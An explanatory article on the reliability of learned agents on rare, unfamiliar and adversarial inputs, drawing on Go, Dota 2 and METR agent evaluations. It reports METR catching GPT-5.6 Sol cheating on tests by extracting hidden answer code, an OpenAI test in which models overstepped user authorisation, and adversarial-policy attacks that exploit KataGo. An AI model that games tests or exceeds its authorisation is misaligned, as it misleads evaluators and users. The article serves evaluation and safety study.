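# Evidence for the Reliability of Learned Agents on Rare and Unfamiliar Inputs

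## Learned agents, rare inputs and the meaning of reliability

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training rather than one that a programmer wrote. Learned agents play board games and video games, drive simulated and real vehicles, control robots and operate other software. The reliability of such an agent is the probability that it works without failure for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Reliability differs from average performance, because an agent can beat most people on average and still fail badly in situations that were rare or absent in its training. A failure that would only lose points in a game can kill people in an aircraft or a car, so whoever approves an agent for that kind of use needs evidence about its failures as well as its average performance.

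### How an agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and it is usually a neural network. Engineers often train the policy by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, the policy picks an action, the surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game. The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward per episode. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives the standard formulation, in which the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones given less weight.

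Training can take millions of episodes, too many to run with real machines. Most of it therefore happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the physics or rules of the agent's surroundings. For games with an opponent, developers often use self-play, in which the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself.

Suppose engineers train a delivery drone's landing policy in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for a clean landing and −100 for a crash. A policy that never crashes averages 1 per landing, while one that crashes once in a million landings averages about 0.9999. A training method that increases the average reward therefore gains little from removing the last crash. Samvelyan adds that reinforcement-learning agents tend to overfit to their training environments, learning habits that work there but fail elsewhere.

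### Failure probability and the operational profile

A failure is an outcome declared unacceptable before the test begins. For the drone, a failure is any landing that hits the ground faster than two metres per second or ends outside the landing pad. A slow, wobbling descent onto the pad earns little reward but is not a failure. A test also needs a procedure for judging whether a failure occurred, which reliability engineers call the oracle. A simulator can measure the speed at touchdown, but an inspector in the field may have only logs and a scratched undercarriage to go on, and may miss a hard landing.

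A policy that no longer changes may do exactly the same thing every time it meets the same situation, which makes it seem odd to speak of its chance of failing. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives two reasons for doing so: the assessor does not know which situations make the software fail, and does not know which situations it will meet. Zhao's subject is language models, but the definitions come from older work on safety-critical software and suit any agent. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations that the system meets in actual use. The failure probability then follows by adding up over all situations x:

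failure probability = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the profile assigns to situation x, and F(x) is 1 if the agent fails there and 0 otherwise. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) equivalently describes an image classifier's failure probability as the share of inputs drawn from the profile that it would misclassify in the long run.

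With an agent, chance also affects what happens during the episode. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates the starting conditions, which a tester can choose, from later random events, which the tester can neither choose nor observe. F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and the sum stays the same. In the paper's experiments, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

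A failure probability such as "one in a million" is incomplete without a unit. Suppose the drone fails on one landing in a million, makes five landings per hour of operation, and makes 2,000 steering decisions during each descent. Its failure probability is then five in a million per hour, one in a million per landing and one in two billion per decision. All three figures describe the same behaviour, so a manufacturer could publish whichever looks best. These conversions also assume that every hour contains five ordinary landings. Zhao notes that measures per demand and measures per mile or hour are not interchangeable and need different statistical models.

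The profile matters just as much. In the table below, the same invented policy serves two depots with different weather.

| | Failure probability per landing | Share of landings at an inland depot | Share of landings at a coastal depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 1 in 10 million | 99% | 70% |
| Strong gust | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 30% |
| All landings | | about 1.1 failures per million | about 30 failures per million |

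The depots use the same policy, but the coastal one has roughly 27 times as many failures per landing. Zhao reports a measured case of the same effect. The language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so its reliability for a given user depends heavily on which kind of question that user asks more often. The scores come from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, who assumed the proportions of each kind of question for illustration and did not measure them among real users.

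The expected number of failures also grows with use. It equals the failure probability per episode times the number of episodes, so an agent that fails once in a million episodes will produce about 1,000 failures in a billion. At that rate, a drone that lands 20 times a day would fail once every 137 years on average. A company with 10,000 such drones makes 200,000 landings a day and should expect a failure every five days. If landings are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n landings is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure probability per landing. For p of one in a million, this is about 10% after 100,000 landings and 63% after a million. If landings are dependent, for instance because a storm reaches half the fleet in one afternoon, the expected number of failures stays the same but they occur in clusters.

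How low the failure probability must be therefore depends on the scale of use and the harm a failure would cause. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The carmaker would be better off not deploying the car unless its failure probability is below one in 100 million per mile. Some life-critical uses require even lower probabilities.

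### Rare, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

Here, an agent's input is the whole situation it has to deal with. For the drone, that means the wind, the surface, the light and whatever happens during the descent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that software with memory can fail because of a sequence of events, none of which would have caused trouble alone. A single camera image is therefore often too small a unit.

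Suppose the drone's simulator produces a violent gust close to the ground in one landing out of 50,000. That gust is a rare input. It belongs to the distribution, and anyone who runs the simulator for long enough will see it many times. Suppose next that a customer has a roof of dark glass solar panels, and the simulator contains only concrete, asphalt and grass. The glass roof is an out-of-distribution input. A billion more simulated landings would not include one, so the engineers can't learn how the drone handles it until they change the simulator or fly to such a roof. Now suppose a person on the ground wants the drone to crash. She moves a printed copy of the landing marker around, watches how the drone reacts, and keeps trying until she finds a movement that tips it over. Her movement is an adversarial input, which an opponent or a search program selects because the agent fails on it.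 Researchers have beaten very strong Go programs in a similar way.

The company can learn from weather records how often violent gusts occur, but no such record gives the frequency of the marker trick, because the person who found it can repeat it at every landing she attends and tell her friends how to do it.

"Rare" and "out-of-distribution" describe how probable an input is, while "adversarial" describes how someone chose it, so one input can have two of these labels. Uesato and colleagues restricted their adversaries to situations within the agent's training distribution, so everything the adversaries found was both adversarial and in-distribution. In contrast, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) lists adversarial attacks as one type of out-of-distribution input, distinguished from ordinary changes of conditions by the attacker's malicious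 intent.

Anyone using these labels also needs to name the distribution they refer to. Landings on glass roofs have probability zero in the simulator but might make up a twentieth of the landings in a sunny suburb, so they would be out-of-distribution for training but quite common in use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls for defining the distribution to suit each application, and for many reinforcement-learning tasks takes it to be the distribution of inputs in the training environment.

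*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for programs that detect unfamiliar images, calls data out-of-distribution when they have arbitrarily small probability density under a reference distribution. The density measures how concentrated probability is around a point. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) describes difficulties that remain even when the density is fully known. One is that a point can have high density without being typical of the distribution. Suppose we model the sideways wind during the drone's descent as a long series of independent random values, each most likely to be near zero. The series with the highest density has zero wind at every instant, but the simulator will practically never produce air that still.

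The label depends most plainly on the description when an input combines familiar conditions. Suppose the drone trained in strong gusts over dry concrete and in calm air over wet metal, but never in strong gusts over wet metal. If the engineers describe the training distribution as a range of winds and a list of surfaces, a landing in strong gusts over wet metal falls inside it. If they describe it as the pairs that the simulator generated, the same landing falls outside. If they instead use the weather at the depot, where gusts and wet surfaces tend to occur together, the landing is merely uncommon.

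Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this middle ground combinatorial interpolation. In their example, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses familiar values in a new pairing. Kirk and colleagues expect such pairings to be much harder for the agent because it never saw friction and gravity vary together. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation, since no training episode had friction that low.

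*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) doubts that a more careful description of the training distribution could settle which inputs belong to it. Its main example is a network that works out an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. If no training picture contained an eagle, then a picture with an eagle in the corner strictly could not have come from the training distribution, though everyone would expect the network to cope. Adding conditions to the description, such as a clear sky, the sun well up and an altitude between 300 and 3,000 feet, never makes it clearly complete. The thesis proposes judging by behaviour instead. An input counts as in-distribution if a correct answer exists and if networks retrained with different random seeds or designs give nearly the same answer with well-calibrated uncertainty. The thesis admits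 that similar networks can agree on a wrong answer. For new combinations, it suggests withholding a random pair of feature values from training and testing on that pair afterwards.

Of the three labels, only "adversarial" implies failure, because people choose adversarial inputs for the errors they cause. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a standard image-recognition task in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the images were visibly different from the training data, but the network still classified four out of five correctly. It also misclassified about one in sixteen of the original images, which were as familiar as test images can be. A safety engineer who counted only unfamiliar inputs as failures would have raised many false alarms and missed the errors on the original images.

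### Whether, how often and how badly

One recorded crash proves that the drone's policy can fail. Engineers call the search for such a case falsification, which Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes as finding any series of disturbances that leads to a failure. A search that finds no failure proves much less, because failures may exist where nobody looked. Ruling them out requires a mathematical proof that covers every situation in a stated set, and the proof holds only for that set.

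Suppose a search for failures finds a crash caused by a gust from the left two seconds before touchdown, then one from the right. Finding it doesn't establish whether it would occur on one landing in a thousand or one in ten billion. To estimate the frequency, testers must draw situations from the operational profile, or draw dangerous ones more often and correct for the difference. Zhao compares finding failures to driving lessons and estimating their frequency to a driving examination. An instructor repeats the manoeuvres that a pupil finds hard, so the pupil's errors in lessons are a poor guide to the number of errors on an ordinary trip. Stanford AI Lab also describes an intermediate task, searching for the most likely failure. Engineers can use the result to decide what to repair first, but the total probability of failure also includes all the less likely failures.

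Faults differ widely in how often they cause failures, so counting them does not measure reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 per year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

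Estimating severity requires another kind of evidence: how heavy the drone is, what lies beneath it and who might be standing there. A common definition of risk, given in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, multiplies the probability of an undesired event by its consequences. Suppose one landing in a thousand breaks a propeller guard worth €200, and one in ten million injures a passer-by at an estimated cost of €2 million. Both risks come to 20 cents per landing. Few people would regard them as equivalent, and a company could absorb a year of broken guards more easily than one lawsuit. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes such cases by defining risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability from safety. A system can be unreliable but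 safe if its frequent failures are harmless, or reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic.

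## What a strong result in a game or simulator shows

Developers often introduce a new agent with a win over a champion or a high score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. It is tempting to infer that an agent this good would also be reliable in use. That inference needs four premises:

1. The agent's average score limits how often it can fail severely.
2. Each kind of situation makes up the same share of the test as it will of actual use.
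3. The simulator, or the rules of the game, behave as the world does.
4. The agent that people use is the one that the testers tested.

If all four are true, the score puts an upper limit on the probability of failure in use. Any one of them can be false even when the other three are true.

### Average scores and severe failures

An average score does limit the rate of severe failures, provided that every such failure costs points. Let D be the smallest number of points that a failure can cost, compared with the best possible score. An agent with failure probability p then averages at least p × D below the best score, which gives

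p ≤ (best possible score − average score) / D

With the delivery drone's rewards of 1 and −100, D is 101, so a long-run average of 0.99 limits crashes to about one landing in 10,000. But the formula uses the true average, and a tester has only an estimate. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 landings will complete 1,000 test landings without a crash about nine times out of ten, and its measured average will then be 1, the highest possible.

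A more serious objection is that some failures don't lower the score. If the reward depends only on where the drone touches down, a landing that injures a bystander can still receive the full reward. D is then zero, so the formula gives no limit. The engineers can penalize injuries in the reward or count them separately, but they can do this only for the kinds of harm they have thought of.

A severe blunder in a game usually loses points, but a program that wins 99.9% of its games can still have a weakness that loses one game in a thousand. KataGo, an open-source Go program that beats the best human players in ordinary play, misjudged large groups of stones that form a ring. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer David Wu estimated that such rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He thinks the network learned a simple way of counting the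 empty points next to a group, which works on branching shapes but counts some points more than once on a ring. Because the simple method works in more than 99.9% of games, a better one would have improved results in training very little. However, opponents can build the rings on purpose, and Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* quotes Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

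### Three match records from 2016 to 2019

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move in the centre, move 78. DeepMind said AlphaGo's network had put the chance of that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, but its estimate of its chance of winning stayed at around 70% and fell sharply only at move 87. A safety system that relied on this estimate would have had no warning for eight moves.

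The match showed that AlphaGo could beat a top player, but it showed very little about how often AlphaGo would fail. One loss in five games is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a long-run loss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. A later version won all 60 of its fast online games against leading professionals around the start of 2017, which is still compatible with a loss rate of nearly 5%.

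OpenAI Five, a system that controlled a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2, left a much longer record. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. According to the company's own paper, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and 29 of those teams won a total of 42. The loss rate was 0.58%, and sampling error alone would put the long-run rate between about 0.4% and 0.8%. That rules out frequent failure against ordinary opponents, which a five-game match could not do. But the loss rate is an average across teams that had different results. Some of the 29 winning teams must have won more than once, and a team that has found a winning strategy can use it again.

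OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions per game, so the same 42 losses amount to one per roughly 3.5 million actions, which sounds close to a safety-critical standard.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II and in 2019 ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Its final version won 61 of 90 anonymous games on the public server. It lost about a third because the server pairs players of similar strength, so an agent near the top of the ranking mostly plays experts. Its rank implies that ordinary players would seldom beat it, but 90 games against strong opponents give a poor estimate of how often they would.

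### Test situations and situations in use

All three records measure performance against the opponents who happened to play. Similarly, the success rate of language-model agents depends on the tasks they are given. OpenAI's researchers delegate part of their work to such agents, which are AI models trained on text and equipped with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. At these rates, a team that delegated nine checks for every coding task would see 74% of its tasks succeed, while a team with the reverse mix would see 30%.

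Developers can weight each kind of task by its share in the operational profile. This works well for kinds of task that the test contains and that stay the same in use, but it can't account for kinds that nobody listed, and the shares change as people learn what an agent does well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed over that period, so the increase could be due to better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

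### Rules, simulators and the world

Tests of a Go program match the conditions it will face in use, because every game has the same rules. This was less true of OpenAI Five, which played a reduced version of Dota 2 with 17 of the game's 117 characters. It is even less true of a drone tested in a simulator, which can only approximate moving air, reflective glass and people who walk onto the landing pad.

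Agents that work on computers can be tested on real computers, but their scores can still mislead because an agent can exploit the scoring system of an artificial task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured capability depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. Counting them as successes would include a method that is useless on a real job, where no answer is hidden in the files. Testers can discard the runs in which they detect cheating, as METR does after automatic and human checks, but undetected cases still affect the score.

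### The tested version and the deployed version

The agent that is used can easily differ from the one that was tested, as AlphaStar's early history shows. In December 2018, early versions won all ten games against two professional players, TLO and MaNa. Those versions received information about the whole visible map at once. For a live match in January 2019, DeepMind used a new version that had to move a camera around the map, as human players do, and MaNa beat it. A single game can't prove that the camera caused the loss, but the agents that won the ten earlier games were not the one that lost.

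A language-model agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step. Changing the scaffold changes the agent, even if the model stays the same. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff choose a scaffold for each model and adjust it to remove spurious failures before the main test. A customer who runs the same model in a different scaffold is using an agent that METR did not test.

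Developers change agents to improve them, and old test results often understate a new version's average reliability. But a change that removes many common failures may add a few rare ones, so it is safer to freeze the version or repeat the tests after every change. Repeating them takes time. METR, for example, needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation.

### Success on repeated attempts

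Even if all four premises held, someone who relies on an agent would need to know whether it will succeed this time, and a result that counts a task as solved after one success in several attempts doesn't show that. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested Agent S3, a program that operates a computer with the help of the model GPT-5, ten times on each task. Agent S3 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so its results were mixed on about 42% of the tasks.

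These two figures also show that the agent's chance of success differs between tasks. It never solved 22% of them. If every task had the same chance of success, 36% for ten successes in a row would imply about 90% per attempt, and the agent would have solved practically every task at least once. The paper attributes the variation to chance events during execution, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's own behaviour.

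*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of consistency across repeated attempts at the same task. Outcome consistency is whether the agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing, trajectory consistency is whether it takes similar steps, and resource consistency is whether it uses similar amounts of computing and money. An agent that fails every time has perfect outcome consistency, so consistency is only part of reliability. Consistency is still useful to engineers, who can plan around a failure that always happens more easily than around one that happens only sometimes.

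METR's time horizons show the effect of demanding a higher success rate. METR pays skilled people to do its test tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The table gives METR's measurements of both for selected models, up to May 2026.

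| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 minutes | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

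Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so their ranking depends on the required success rate. The ranking is uncertain because METR has few very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus's 50% horizon. Human times for long tasks are also often estimated rather than measured. METR's (2026) enlarged test has 228 tasks, 31 of which were estimated to take humans eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

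An 80% success rate is still far below what a safety-critical use requires. METR gives no 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But METR's fitted curve, which is S-shaped against the logarithm of human time, implies that the 99% horizon equals the 50% horizon divided by the 3.3rd power of the ratio in the table. For GPT-5 that is about 24 seconds. This estimate is unreliable because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI models hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, contrary to what METR's curve assumes. The estimate still illustrates how quickly the usable task length may shrink as the required success rate rises.

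An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. But METR makes only six attempts per task, and an agent that fails one time in four would pass all six about 18% of the time.

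Later models have gone well beyond those in the table. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November 2026 update that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found shorter horizons in records of real work inside two companies than in estimates from benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts these internal horizons at about 16 and nine minutes. Part of the gap may come from employees delegating tasks that no one could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Naam also converted the benchmark figures from a general capability index, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

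The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capability index. A model can thus lead a capability ranking and still do work that doesn't meet an employer's standard.

### Whether more capable agents fail less often

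There is a good argument that capability brings reliability. A long task gives an agent many opportunities to make a fatal mistake, so an agent that finishes long tasks must make them rarely. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same for every minute of human work, an increase in the 50% horizon from 4 minutes to 16 hours would mean this chance had fallen by a factor of 240. Under the same assumption, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The ratios in the table are higher, because an agent will fail some tasks however carefully it works, but they did not rise steadily from 2023 to 2026.

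The 80% horizon rose about 300-fold over those three years, so newer models fail far less often on tasks of any given length. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. The trend is also more robust than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation.

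OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on working out the logic of programs without their source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first attempt and 68.7% when it was allowed four. Astra's figures were 88.0% and 99.2%. About 71% of Sol's first-attempt failures were on tasks that it didn't solve in four attempts, compared with 7% of Astra's. Nearly all of Astra's first-attempt failures were therefore on tasks that it could solve but sometimes didn't.

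The improvement extends to behaviour that matters for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond what its users authorised when a task is difficult or impossible. A 2026 hacking incident involving the company Hugging Face informed the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's safeguards, overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none. That is a large change whatever the number of cases, but an agent that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks could also score zero.

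It is harder to say whether this trend will continue to safety-critical levels of reliability. The failure rate in the program-analysis test fell by a factor of about 3.7 from one model to the other. It would have to fall by the same factor nine more times to get from 12% to one in a million. That might happen quickly at the present pace of development, but the trend comes from tasks that testers thought of and can score, and the failure rate in rare situations may not follow it. KataGo became stronger than any human player without learning to judge large rings of stones. Wu reported in a comment that KataGo's predictions for such positions changed dramatically within two months once the developers started a few tenths of a percent of the training games from boards that already contained a ring.

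## Average and worst-case performance in the Go experiments

Researchers discovered KataGo's trouble with rings of stones by training a second program solely to beat it. That program played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won nearly every game against KataGo. Both results are possible because an agent's performance depends on its opponent. In a two-player game, an agent's average-case performance is its mean result over some population of opponents, such as the members of a Go server. Its worst-case performance is its result against the opponent that does best against it while playing by the rules.

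### Exploitability and self-play

In a zero-sum game such as Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. Perfect play guarantees each side a certain expected result, called the minimax value. An agent's exploitability is the amount by which its most damaging opponent can exceed that value:

exploitability = best opponent's expected result against the agent − that opponent's minimax value

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the minimax value is 0. Suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always picks paper gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average, which is the player's exploitability. Against opponents who pick uniformly at random, the player breaks even, so a long record of such rounds would not reveal the weakness.

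Nobody can compute the best opponent for a Go program, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers instead train an opponent against one fixed agent, and call the learned strategy an adversarial policy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out that this policy's results give only a lower limit on the agent's exploitability, since a better opponent may exist.

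In theory, self-play should remove exploitable weaknesses. In one idealised version, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the other's play so far. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one player picks rock too often, the other switches to paper, which makes rock less attractive. In zero-sum games, the averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Each of these strategies has an exploitability of zero.

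In practice, self-play makes small adjustments to a network based on a sample of games against a recent copy of itself, rather than finding the best reply to that copy. If each version learns only to beat the latest one, training can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A copy also shares the agent's errors. If the network wrongly rates large rings as safe, the copy will rate an attack on a ring as hopeless and seldom try it, so the network will rarely lose a training game because of the error. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect a cause of this kind, in which an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

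### The attack on KataGo

In 2020, Adam Gleave and others trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by self-play. The adversaries could often win by causing small changes in the robots' movements. But the robots performed below human level, so a more capable agent might not have the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

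The adversary could make only legal moves. The researchers could show KataGo's network any position and see its output, but could not read or change its internal values. The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo so that the adversary had a chance of winning, then moved on to stronger versions and more search as it improved.

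A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the computer scoring rules put the adversary ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) recounts that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, because it depends on computer scoring. The researchers then wrote a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

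Training an adversary against this patched KataGo produced the ring attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, slowly surrounds it, and fills the last empty points. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

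The adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. Two perfect players who took black and white equally often would each win half their games, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47 percentage points. More search reduced the adversary's win rate to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end home hardware, so search offers little practical protection.

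Training the ring adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so its wins over KataGo don't come from general strength at Go. Even at a superhuman level, players therefore can't all be ranked in a single order of strength, since amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

The weakness extends to other programs. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Gleave and colleagues say that the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against these programs. In a separate project, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent to play against a private copy of AlphaZero, a program whose training method KataGo largely follows. This opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search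 and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits.

People can carry out the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading programs.

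In ordinary play, the best humans need extra stones against KataGo. In July 2026, South Korea's top player, Shin Jinseo, played it with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game and won the second by four and a half points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. He went on to win the series, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

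### Three attempts to remove the weakness

A beginner can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, so one might expect a superhuman program to learn to do so quickly. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, using adversaries newly trained against each defended program, because an attacker would also adapt.

KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training. The December 2023 network never lost to the original ring adversary, but further training raised the adversary's win rate to 92%, with only a slight variation on the original strategy and 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Another adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024 the developers added examples of both attacks to the training games, yet the May 2024 network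 still lost most of its games to an adversary that made larger, oblong rings.

Tseng and colleagues next alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new version of the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. After the ninth defence, KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The researchers then trained an adversary that had taken no part in the rounds. It used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power and learned another version of the ring attack.

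The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design might explain the faulty counting on rings. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. It still lost to ring attacks, and it misjudged rings even on a small 11-by-11 board.

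| Defended program | Adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
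| Vision transformer | Retrained on rings | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The original KataGo lost 72% of games at ten million visits, whereas the nine-round version lost 42% at 65,536 visits, even though less search usually makes KataGo easier to attack. But none of the defended programs met the goal of avoiding blunders that a human would not make.

The results also bear on whether KataGo has one or two faults that training could remove or an endless supply of them, a question raised in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Most of the successful adversaries used rings. Some had started from an earlier ring adversary and may have inherited the strategy, but the separately trained one started from a version that did not use rings. This suggests that KataGo has a small number of broad weaknesses, each with many variants. Training KataGo on one variant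 only partly protects it against the next, even though a person sees them as the same trick.

It is unclear how vulnerable KataGo is now. According to the project's site, KataGo's training switched to transformers in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure ordinary strength and give little indication of how KataGo would do against opponents who deliberately attack rings. Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that a transformer alone may not be enough to fix the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper one might be.

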